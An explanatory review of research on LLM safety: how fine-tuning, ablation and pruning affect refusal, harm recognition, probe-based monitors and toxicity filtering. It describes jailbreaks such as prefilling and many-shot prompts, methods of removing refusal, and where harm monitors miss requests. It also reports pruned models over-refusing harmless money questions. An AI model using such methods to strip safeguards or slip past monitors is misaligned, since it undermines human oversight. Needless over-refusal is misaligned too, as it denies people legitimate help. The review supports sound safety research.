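Fine-tuning would be expected to cause some change in what the model computes at the end of the prompt, because it trains the model on answers and the model computes the first word of its answer there. To measure this general change, Cao and colleagues froze a second probe that had learned to tell long requests from short ones. They defined "long" separately within the harmful and harmless sets, so length didn't predict whether a request was harmful.

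The table gives median retention for this control and for several versions of the harmfulness test. "Weakened" and "held" refer to refusal.

| Probe or test set | End of instruction, weakened | End of instruction, held | End of prompt, weakened | End of prompt, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, refitted | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Request length, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
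| Harmfulness, XSTest requests | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Harmfulness, unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The length probe lost separation at the end of the prompt in every model, so fine-tuning disturbs that position in general. But the harmfulness probe followed refusal much more closely. For each of the eight original models, every fine-tuned version with weakened refusal had lower retention on the harmfulness probe than every version that kept refusing. The length probe showed this pattern for only two of the eight. Refitting the harmfulness probe recovered about half the loss, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved part of the information to other directions and made the rest harder for any linear probe to read.

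The probes did worse on requests from unseen sources. The researchers took harmful requests from two other collections, and harmless ones from ordinary conversations and from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. Where refusal had weakened, the probes at the end of the instruction retained a median of only 0.84 of their separation. That separation was also lower to begin with. In the original models, the probes' AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against OR-Bench-Hard.

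The original threshold also transferred badly. At the end of the instruction, it caught only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests in the original models. At the end of the prompt, it caught 97% to 99%, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which safety-trained models tend to refuse. Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor calibrated on the original model's activations at the end of the instruction keeps working after harmless fine-tuning. That may be true for requests similar to the calibration set, but with this threshold the monitor would have missed 49% to 73% of the unfamiliar harmful requests even before any fine-tuning.

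### How easy the requests were to separate

In their main test, Cao and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections, and harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *False Sense of Security* that these sources are easy to tell apart. When they trained and tested classifiers on such datasets, probes scored above 98%, and classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%.

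They then had a language model rewrite the harmful requests to remove only the harm, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", for example. The probes correctly classified 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the requests in these collections at least as much as their content.

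If a frozen probe mostly detects phrasing, its success after fine-tuning mostly shows that the model still registers phrasing, and there is little reason to expect fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless examples to remove that. Cao and colleagues got the same result when they repeated their test on pairs of harmful and harmless requests with equal word counts, which rules out length as the explanation but not style.

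XSTest is a more convincing test because it pairs alarming words with both harmful and harmless meanings. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes beat text-only classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest. He trained the probes on four pretrained base models and applied them unchanged to later versions, including chat models. The direction from the harmless average to the harmful average had rotated by 17° to 35° in these versions, but AUROC changed by less than 0.03. A 30° rotation can have little effect because the cosine of 30° is about 0.87, so most of the separation still lies along the old direction.

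Tsatsos's probes did worse on OR-Bench. They wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of requests that only sounded harmful, and their lead over the text classifiers shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model. Together with the XSTest results, this suggests that activations carry information about harm beyond the wording, and that most of this information survives harmless fine-tuning. It does not suggest that models recognize harm as reliably as an AUROC of 0.9987 would imply.

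Harmful fine-tuning can do more damage. It barely changed Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found more varied effects at the end of the prompt in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, and their frozen probes then had AUROCs from 0.750 to 0.995. In the worst cases, the probes did worse than a classifier based on word counts, which scored about 0.84. The original threshold failed much more often than the ranking did. In 49 of 72 measurements, it classified no more than 60% of the requests correctly because the scores had shifted as a group.

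Lee and colleagues also fitted probes on three base models without safety training. These probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the same prompts, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for probes on the safety-trained versions. Most of what a probe detects is therefore present before safety training, which helps explain why its score changes so little when a model stops refusing.

### Decodable information and used information

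A probe can show that information is decodable from a model's activations, but not that the model's output depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists three reasons why a probe can succeed even when the output doesn't depend on the property being probed. The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property, as phrasing accompanies harm in these datasets. Later layers may not use the information. A sufficiently flexible probe can also fit noise.

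Testing whether a model uses the information that a probe reads requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers remove that information and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and broke its activations into thousands of simpler features. They ranked these features twice, first by how closely each matched the probe's direction and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only about 12% of the top features in one ranking were also at the top of the other.

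Removing features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was narrower, 12% against 8.5%. So even a probe that finds a direction the model uses can depend heavily on features that hardly affect the model's answer.

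Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The ablation and reply-inversion experiments on other chat models show that a harmfulness direction can influence what a model does, but they don't show that a fine-tuned model still uses it. The signal might remain at the end of the instruction without affecting anything later in the network.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to causal evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training until it complied with none of their harmful test requests, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose to between 60% and 86%, depending on how much safety training it had received. They also translated each layer's activations into scores for possible next words. The scores for refusal words still rose through the network, but the scores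 for words that begin a compliant answer now rose more.

They also copied activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. But the final layer's activations nearly determine the next word, so copying them is close to copying the answer. In five of Cao and colleagues' eight models, the end-of-prompt difference was already visible halfway through the network, so the problem probably begins before the final layer.

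Guo and colleagues' repair is more informative. Just ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero, which would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch which requests are harmful. But a model that refused everything would also reach zero, and the researchers' multiple-choice tests of general ability would not detect that. They also started the model's reply with an apology, which cut harmful compliance from 60% to 2% in one version and from 86% to 35% in another. This is weaker evidence, because a refusal naturally follows an apology whatever the user asked.

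*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports that training speech models on harmless audio raised their compliance with harmful requests to as much as 87%. Because the component that converts sound into activations stayed frozen, the researchers infer that the models still detected harm but stopped refusing. The frozen component shows only that the same sound information reaches the language model, which has to understand the request and which the training did change. The researchers measured a refusal direction inside the language model but did not probe for harmfulness. They also assert that fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal in text models, which Cao and colleagues' results contradict.

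A model that recognizes harm and uses that information may still answer in different ways, so a developer needs a separate probe to predict its behaviour. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to recognize harmful requests and another to predict unsafe answers, both reading the end of the prompt. For a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the first gave a score of 0.998 and the second 0.069. Both were right, since the request was harmful and Llama 3.1 8B refused it. Among harmful requests alone, the second probe predicted which answers would be unsafe with an AUROC of 0.973.

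### When refusal loss spreads

Some developers want to remove only some of a model's refusals. A company that tests computer security, for example, may need help with attacks that a general chatbot should decline. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tried this by unlearning a model's refusals in one area, without removing any knowledge or training it on harmful answers. They collected the model's own refusals and trained it to make them less likely by minimizing

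*L* = −(2/*β*) × average of log *σ*(−*β* log(*p*/*p₀*))

where *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives to a refusal, *p₀* is the probability that the original gave to it, *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), and *β* controls how sharply the loss responds. With *β* = 1, the loss starts at 1.39 for a refusal that is as likely as before, and falls to 0.81 once the refusal is half as likely.

The table gives refusal rates in four of the seven areas the researchers tested. Their "Safety" category contains requests they drew from several general safety benchmarks.

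| Model | Refusals removed | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 67% | 94% | 96.5% | 100% |
| | cybersecurity | 6% | 64% | 94.5% | 99% |
| | safety | 10% | 36.6% | 39.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| | cybersecurity | 10% | 91% | 94.5% | 100% |
| | safety | 13% | 18.3% | 62% | 71% |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had fairly limited side effects, mostly on safety refusals in Mistral. Removing safety refusals had much broader side effects. In both models, it left cybersecurity refusals even rarer than the safety refusals the training targeted. Training on compliant answers instead of unlearning had similarly broad side effects.

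Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the original models' activations at layer 5, an early layer. For each of the two target areas, they computed the main axis along which activations vary and measured its cosine similarity to the activations for requests in the other areas. In Mistral, the cybersecurity axis was most similar to safety requests, while the safety axis overlapped broadly with every area. This matches how far the loss of refusal spread in each case. With only two target areas, this is a correlation at best, and the loss may have spread further from the safety category because that category was already a mixture. They compared activations only from before unlearning, so the comparison can't show whether recognition in the affected areas declined along with refusal.

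Adding examples of proper refusals from the affected areas to the training data partly contained the spread. Cybersecurity refusals recovered to 69.5% in Mistral, slightly above their original rate, but only to 55% in Qwen. Refusals of biased requests recovered to 56.5% and 70%, well below their original rates.

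## Disabling harmful answers, and what happens to judgment

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and leave its recognition of harm largely intact. Orgad and colleagues instead disabled the harmful answers. They found the weights that a model relies on when it writes malware or hate speech, set them to zero, and then asked the model to judge requests for such things. In their tests, the model's judgment mostly survived, with some side effects. It should have failed along with the harmful answers if a model must be able to produce harm in order to recognize it. Removing refusal damaged the model's judgment far more than disabling its harmful answers did.

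### Choosing which weights to remove

Setting chosen weights to zero is pruning, which developers normally use to make models smaller. To find the right weights, Orgad and colleagues first needed harmful answers, which safety-trained models refuse to write. They disabled each model's refusals and had it answer 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. For a request *x* with harmful answer *y*, the loss is

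*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The less likely the answer, the higher the loss. Each weight *w* then gets the score

*I*(*w*) = *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*w*, so the loss changes by roughly −*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is −*I*(*w*). If the score is negative, removing the weight therefore raises the loss, which makes the harmful answer less likely.

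For example, a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −3 has a score of −0.06. Removing it raises the loss by about 0.06 and multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by *e*^−0.06, or about 0.94, so the weight helps to produce that answer. If the gradient were +3, the score would be +0.06, and removing the weight would make the answer about 6% more likely. The method that Orgad and colleagues adapted uses the absolute value of the score, so it would treat the two weights alike. They kept the sign because pruning weights with positive scores makes a model more harmful.

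A weight that helps to write malware may also help to write a cake recipe. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over all the harmful answers and then scored every weight again on 412 harmless examples from Alpaca. This time they did use the absolute value, to protect any weight with a large effect on ordinary answers in either direction. The weights to prune are a set difference:

*S*(*p*, *q*) = (top share *q* for harmful answers) − (top share *p* for ordinary answers)

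For Llama 3.1 8B, *q* was 0.004% and *p* was 0.07%, so the list of protected weights was about 17 times as long as the list of candidates. The researchers tried many combinations of *q* and *p*. Among those that brought the StrongREJECT score for harmful answers below 0.1 on a validation set, they kept the one that reduced accuracy the least on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. After the subtraction, they removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

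### What pruning did to harmful answers

A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests, so measuring its ability to answer them requires a jailbreak. One of the simplest jailbreaks is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. Under prefilling, pruning cut the average StrongREJECT score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0.00 in Qwen2.5 14B. Trivia accuracy fell by about four percentage points in both models.

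Pruning also protected against several other attacks. A role-play prompt combined with translation into nine languages lost more than 99% of its effect on all three models tested. An optimized string of characters, which had raised Llama's score to 0.28, raised the pruned version's to only 0.002. Other attacks still partly worked. When the prompt began with 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, the pruned Llama scored 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the original. With 16 such exchanges, the pruned version scored slightly higher than the original.

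In the hardest test, the researchers also removed refusal and then prefilled the reply. On requests from a collection they had not used for pruning, Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.13, and the pruned Qwen2.5 32B still scored 0.46. So pruning only partly removes the ability to produce harm, and if judgment survives in these models, some of that ability does too.

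Where pruning stopped harmful answers, the models often repeated themselves instead. Asked about poisoning someone's food and given a compliant opening, one pruned model repeated a single letter. In other cases the model kept repeating disapproving phrases. These outputs look more like a failure to turn the request into a fluent answer than like ignorance of poisons.

Two controls suggest that the choice of weights mattered. In the first, Orgad and colleagues pruned randomly chosen weights, matched to the original set in number, location and size. This barely changed harmful answers or general ability. In the second, they left the top-ranked weights alone and pruned the next ones in the ranking. This reduced harmful answers, but less than pruning the top-ranked weights had, and the difference was largest under the strongest attack. In Llama, pruning the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction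 following more.

They also tried to remove factual knowledge by the same method, scoring weights on trivia answers. As trivia accuracy fell, harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so the method could not separate the two. The method worked for harmful answers, but it is not guaranteed to work for other abilities.

### One mechanism for many harms

Orgad and colleagues next asked whether each type of harm has its own weights. They scored the weights using examples of one type, after removing any that also belonged to the type they would test. For instance, a request for malware that steals personal data counts as both malware and a privacy violation, so they dropped it when testing one against the other. Removing the weights for malware also greatly reduced the model's output of hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped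 much more than they did with the weights for trivia.

Malware and hate speech have few facts in common, so the shared weights are unlikely to be mainly a store of technical knowledge. They might serve something more general, such as carrying out a request of a kind the model has learned to refuse. But they do not serve bad conduct in general. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, such as reckless financial tips, can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Pruning the weights for harmful answers before fine-tuning reduced this effect only occasionally. Pruning weights that the researchers selected using the bad advice worked much better.

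The shared weights are also spread widely through the network. Orgad and colleagues looked for a short run of layers where pruning would have as much effect as pruning throughout the model. For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers were enough in each model. For harmful answers, they had to prune half the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in the two Qwen models. They presented an earlier version of the work at the 2026 ICML conference as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, and later dropped "unified" from the title. The weights do seem to be shared between harms, but the "mechanism" is not a compact part of the network.

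Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, reach a different conclusion about where harmful answers come from. They ran pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through six models with one to seven billion parameters, copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, and measured how far the prediction of the next word moved towards the harmless prediction. The largest shifts came from the late layers' MLP blocks, which process each token separately. They conclude that early layers detect a prompt's harmfulness and late layers generate the harmful content. However, their measure covers every difference between the two predictions, including the change of topic if the harmless prompt replaces a bomb with a cake, and the change from refusing to answering. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about the source of harmful answers than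 the effect of pruning.

### Safety training makes harmful answers separable

Orgad and colleagues found that the weights a model uses to write harmful text are more separate from its other weights after safety training than before. In the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, pruning could cut harmful answers under prefilling by at most 57% without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. In the safety-trained version, it could cut them by 95% within the same limit.

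Published versions of OLMo 3 from each stage of its training show when this separation develops. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful answers within the same 10-point limit. For the last column, the researchers also removed refusal before testing.

| Training stage | Reduction under prefilling | Refusals before and after pruning | Reduction with refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | 33% → 8% | – |
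| Later pretraining on selected data | 55% | 45% → 13% | – |
| Extension to long texts | 78% | 50% → 50% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 46% → 96% | 38.5% |
| Preference training | 98% | 79% → 99% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 87% → 98% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, pruning seemed to work well, but mainly because the pruned model refused more. Once the researchers removed refusal, most of the effect disappeared. Preference training then teaches the model to favour better answers over worse ones, and from that stage on, pruning worked even without refusal. A version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, but without explicit safety training, resembled the model after supervised fine-tuning, with a reduction of about 40%.

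The 10-point limit is generous for OLMo, which answers fewer than half the trivia questions to begin with. With a five-point limit, the last two reductions fall to 83% and 73%, still about twice the 38.5% from the supervised stage. Because the stages differ in more than their training method, Orgad and colleagues leave open whether preference training itself produces the separation or whether any further training would. Results also varied with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. They could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so only with a significant loss of that ability at 7 billion, and had the most success at 14 and 32 billion.

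The finding that models can still judge harm after pruning therefore applies to fairly large models with full safety training. A model that is small or has only been pretrained may not have a distinct set of harm-producing weights to remove.

### Judgment after the harmful answers are gone

Orgad and colleagues tested recognition by putting a yes-or-no question about harmfulness before each request, and tested explanation by asking the model to analyse why a request was harmful.

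The pruned models refused almost anything that mentioned harm, including requests to judge or explain it, so the researchers began the replies for them. They used a neutral opening like "the answer is" to test recognition, and the first ten tokens of an expected reply to test explanation. The first four rows of the table show results with these openings, and the last three show how often the models refused without them.

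| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | Qwen2.5 14B, original | Qwen2.5 14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (StrongREJECT) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Explanation quality (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
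| Refuses to say whether a request is harmful | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Refuses to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Both pruned models still recognized harm. The pruned Qwen flagged 90% of the harmful requests and answered neither yes nor no to the rest. Its explanations got noticeably worse, though. Their score fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a scale that starts at 1, a drop that is hard to call "minimal," the word Orgad and colleagues use.

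The false alarms matter most when such a model is used as a monitor. Suppose the model checks 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The original Llama would flag all or nearly all of the 10 and about 20 harmless requests. The pruned one would flag all 10 and about 317 harmless requests. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because the harmless requests in the test were counterparts of harmful ones, and most ordinary requests are nothing like them. Even so, a flag from the pruned model is much weaker evidence that a request is harmful than a flag from the original.

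Llama may have only become quicker to say "yes", rather than worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. Suppose the model has an internal harm score that follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of request, and it says "yes" above some threshold. The original rates of 99% for harmful requests and 2% for harmless ones then put the two averages about 4.4 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold until the model flags 32% of harmless requests would make it flag over 99.9% of harmful ones, which rounds to the observed 100%. A lower threshold alone could therefore explain Llama's numbers, but it would explain Qwen's less easily, because Qwen raised more false alarms and also gave fewer clear answers on harmful requests.

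A general shift towards caution would also explain why the pruned models refuse so much. Orgad and colleagues tested for this shift with harmless questions about money, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as those for advice on insider trading. The original Llama refused 2% of these questions and the pruned one refused 70%. After pruning, Qwen2.5 14B rarely refused, but it opened 73% of its replies with an apology before answering. Standard tests of general ability contain few questions of this kind, so they would not reveal the problem.

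### Removing refusal does more damage

Orgad and colleagues also pruned refusal in two ways and repeated the tests. First, they used a method that Wei and colleagues had developed in 2024, scoring weights on the model's own refusals. This removed about 2,600 times as many weights as Orgad and colleagues' original method. The second way was narrower. They used their original ranking but removed weights from the opposite end, where the most positive scores on harmful answers mark the weights that hold such answers back.

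| Model | Refusal pruning | Refuses harmful requests | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Explanation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | broad | 11% | 99% | 63% | 3.8 |
| | narrow | 6% | 99% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | broad | 19% | 18% | 12% | 2.4 |
| | narrow | 4% | 63% | 0% | 3.7 |

After broad pruning, Qwen flagged 18% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Its answers had an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing, compared with about 0.995 for the original model and about 0.9 for the version with harmful answers disabled. Llama instead called most harmless requests harmful.

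Qwen's explanations remained fluent but were often wrong. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, it answered that "pirate software" was ambiguous and might mean software for games about pirates. For a plan to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers used for attacks, it cited the large amount of time and money required. For a request for a message encouraging self-harm, it pointed to a typing error. The model could evidently still look for faults in a request, but it no longer identified the harm.

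Narrow pruning damaged explanation in a different way, as the models tended to carry out the harmful request when the researchers had asked them only to analyse it. A low score may then be weak evidence of whether the model understood the harm, because it never gave an explanation. The same could be true of some of the recognition failures, but the researchers measured only what the models wrote, not whether their activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In the models that Cao and colleagues had fine-tuned on harmless data, activations at the end of the instruction still showed that separation even when the model complied with most harmful requests. Pruning may also have left the separation intact and damaged only the model's ability to report it.

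Broad pruning hardly affected Qwen's fluency on trivia questions and lowered its accuracy by five points, so general damage can't explain the fall from 99% to 18%. But it removed so many weights that some may have been used directly for judgment and had little to do with refusal.

A gentler way of removing refusal gives mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ablated the refusal direction at one layer in three models and tested them on 48 scenarios with a forced choice between moral judgments.

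| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Correct judgments before | Correct judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60% |

The changes of two or three scenarios in OLMo and Qwen are within the range that random ablations produced. Llama got seven more scenarios wrong, while ablating random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 75%. Its judgment also began to decline before its refusals did. With the ablation at half strength, its accuracy had dropped by eight points, but it still refused 90% of harmful requests.

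Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to what refusal depends on in each model. The test copied the part of the activations that carries moral content from one request to a matched request, then measured how much the models' tendencies to refuse and to condemn changed. In OLMo, this part accounted for about 66% of the full effect on judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. In Llama, it accounted for roughly 80% of both. If Llama's refusals depend on the same broad moral content as its judgments, removing the refusal direction would also remove some of that content. This explanation fits the results, but the OLMo figures come from 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero.

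Different models were vulnerable in the two sets of experiments. Broad pruning ruined recognition in Qwen2.5 14B, but ablating one direction hardly affected judgment in Qwen2.5 7B. The experiments used different tests and models of different sizes, and broad pruning, which removed more than a hundred million weights, is a much larger change than ablating one direction. So removing refusal does not always harm judgment, and a developer would have to check each model and method.

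Reblitz-Richardson's probes support the idea that ablation mainly impairs the use of information. After ablation, the probes still identified moral content with perfect accuracy in all three models, including the Llama version that judged worse. In OLMo, the directions for moral content had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, with a cosine of 0.999, while the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. Since the representation of moral content formed before post-training built refusal, it probably does not depend on the refusal direction, although the model's answers to questions about harm clearly can.

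### Trying to remove recognition itself

If recognition had its own small set of weights, Orgad and colleagues should have been able to prune those too, but in Llama they could not. As they pruned more of the weights that scored highly for recognition, Llama got worse at recognizing harm, answering trivia and writing coherent text, and at higher levels of pruning all three abilities collapsed. The method could isolate harmful answers and refusal in the same model. One explanation is that Llama recognizes harm with the same weights it uses to understand language in general, as one would expect if recognizing that a request is harmful is mostly a matter of understanding what it means.

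After the researchers pruned recognition from Qwen, it answered "no" every time it was asked whether a request was harmful. Yet it still refused 81% of harmful requests, and when the researchers wrote the start of its reply, its explanations of the harm scored 4.5 out of 5. A model that had lost the concept of harm could hardly explain it so well, so pruning probably removed the "yes" to this question and left most of the understanding intact. The model's average score on a set of reasoning tests also fell from 66% to 51%. Some of those tests consist of yes-or-no questions, so the damage may not have been specific to harm.

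Pruning the weights for explanation also affected more than explanation. Llama became incoherent on every task related to harm, but not on trivia. Qwen's explanations got worse, and it gave harmful answers more often under prefilling, with the average score rising from 0.17 to 0.51. Some of the weights that help Qwen explain harm therefore seem to help it refuse as well.

### How much the dissociation proves

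Orgad and colleagues pruned a model's ability to give harmful answers and its ability to refuse, and found that pruning either ability left the other intact. They call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. If one patient can understand speech but not produce it, producing speech may just be harder. If a second patient can produce speech but not understand it, difficulty can't explain both cases, and the two abilities probably rely on separate mechanisms.

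Part of this result is less impressive than the term suggests. When a harmful request is direct, refusing and complying are nearly opposites, so a model that stops refusing will almost always comply more. With the narrow method, the two sets of weights also can't overlap, because it removes weights with positive scores, while the pruning of harmful answers removes weights with negative scores from the same ranking. The test that disabled both refusal and harmful answers provides better evidence. The models then often neither refused nor gave usable help, which would not happen if pruning harmful answers only made models refuse more.

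Two abilities can rely on different weights and still depend on each other, so a small overlap between their weights proves little by itself. Orgad and colleagues measured overlap as the number of weights two sets share divided by the number that belong to either, and every pair of abilities scored below 0.033. Yet pruning the weights for refusal severely damaged Qwen's ability to recognize harm.

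Pruning also has a more basic limit as a test of the original worry, because it doesn't remove all the knowledge behind harmful answers. When the researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, harmful answers partly came back. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model how malware works or how fraud is done, so much of that knowledge must have remained. The recovered answers often had little substance. When asked to develop a tool that writes fake reviews, the unpruned Llama, after the same fine-tuning, described how the tool would generate reviewers' names, photos and histories, whereas the pruned one gave a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, respectively, which made the pruned model look more capable than it was. A second judge, which rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, gave the unpruned models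 a median of 9 out of 10 and the pruned ones lower scores.

Incomplete recovery may mean that pruning destroyed some knowledge, or that 30 examples were not enough to restore access to it. Either way, the pruned models still had hazardous knowledge but had trouble turning it into answers. That they could still judge harm counts against the idea that a model must be able to produce harmful answers in order to recognize harm, but it can't show whether a model that never learned the underlying facts would recognize harm equally well.

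### Dependencies that run one way

Removing refusal from Qwen2.5 14B reduced its yes-or-no judgments of harm almost to guesswork, but removing those judgments left most of its refusals in place. This is the clearest case in these experiments of one ability depending on another but not the reverse. Stated judgment relies on something that refusal also needs, but refusal can work in a model that no longer labels anything harmful. A developer who removes refusals to get a frank classifier may therefore end up with an inaccurate one.

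Harmful answers and judgment are not linked in this way. Removing the weights behind harmful answers left the models able to recognize nearly all the harmful requests, though it made them overcautious and their explanations somewhat worse. It is harder to tell whether harmful answers depend on judgment. Pruning explanation in Qwen made harmful answers more common, so a model at least does not seem to need to explain harm well in order to cause it. In Llama, the researchers could not remove recognition separately, and they found that it depended only on the general ability to understand language.

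## Removing toxic text from the training data

The models in the pruning experiments had all trained on plenty of harmful text, so those experiments could not show what happens when a model sees little of it. Researchers have studied that case mostly by filtering hateful and abusive text out of the pretraining data, training a model on the rest, and measuring how well it detects toxicity. This tests the weaker version of the worry, that recognition depends on examples of harmful text. In models with one to two billion parameters, filtering weakens detection, but usually only a little. For refusal, replacing harmful text with explanations of the harm seems to work better than keeping or deleting the text.

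Most toxicity filters block certain web addresses, search for listed words, or score text with a classifier, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). Developers still use such filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developer filtered harmful and sexual content out of the pretraining data and then added safety training.

### What filtering does to detection

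In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered versions of two public collections. C4 consists of cleaned web pages, and the Pile adds books, research papers, code and other sources. The researchers scored each document with Perspective API, a classifier trained on forum comments that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They removed every document that scored above a threshold, and tried thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried a blocklist of "bad" words and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

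To measure detection, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text and tested it on new examples from the same datasets. To measure generation, they had the models continue prompts and counted the continuations that Perspective API scored as toxic. The table shows the average change relative to a model trained on the unfiltered data.

| Collection | Filter | Data kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic generation |
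|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | inverse | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| | threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| | threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| | threshold 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| | threshold 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| | blocklist | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| The Pile | threshold 0.3 | 60% | −2.7% | −31.1% |

Even the strictest filter reduced toxic generation about ten times as much as it reduced toxicity detection. Most of the loss in detection came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers. On its hardest round, the strictest filter lowered the C4 model's score from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

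The drop in toxicity detection doesn't seem to come from having less training data. When Longpre and colleagues removed the Pile's biomedical papers, which made up 15% of the data, detection fell by 0.2%. Removing the most toxic 9% lowered it by 1.0%. Filtering C4 for text quality improved detection, even though it removed more than half of the data.

However, every model had trained on labelled toxic examples before the test. The results show how well a model can learn to detect toxicity after pretraining on filtered data, and they may understate how much worse it would do without those labelled examples.

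In an earlier experiment, reported in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) fitted a toxicity classifier to the internal representations of 1.4-billion-parameter models without changing the models themselves. The classifier's F1 score, which is high only if it catches most toxic texts and raises few false alarms, was 0.78 for the model trained on ordinary C4 and 0.73 for the model trained on the most strictly filtered version. But that filter had removed 78% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, so some of the drop in F1 may reflect a generally weaker model. Filtering did hurt prediction more on toxic text, though, raising the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) by 34% on the most toxic documents and by 7% on the least toxic ones.

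### Harmless text that filters remove

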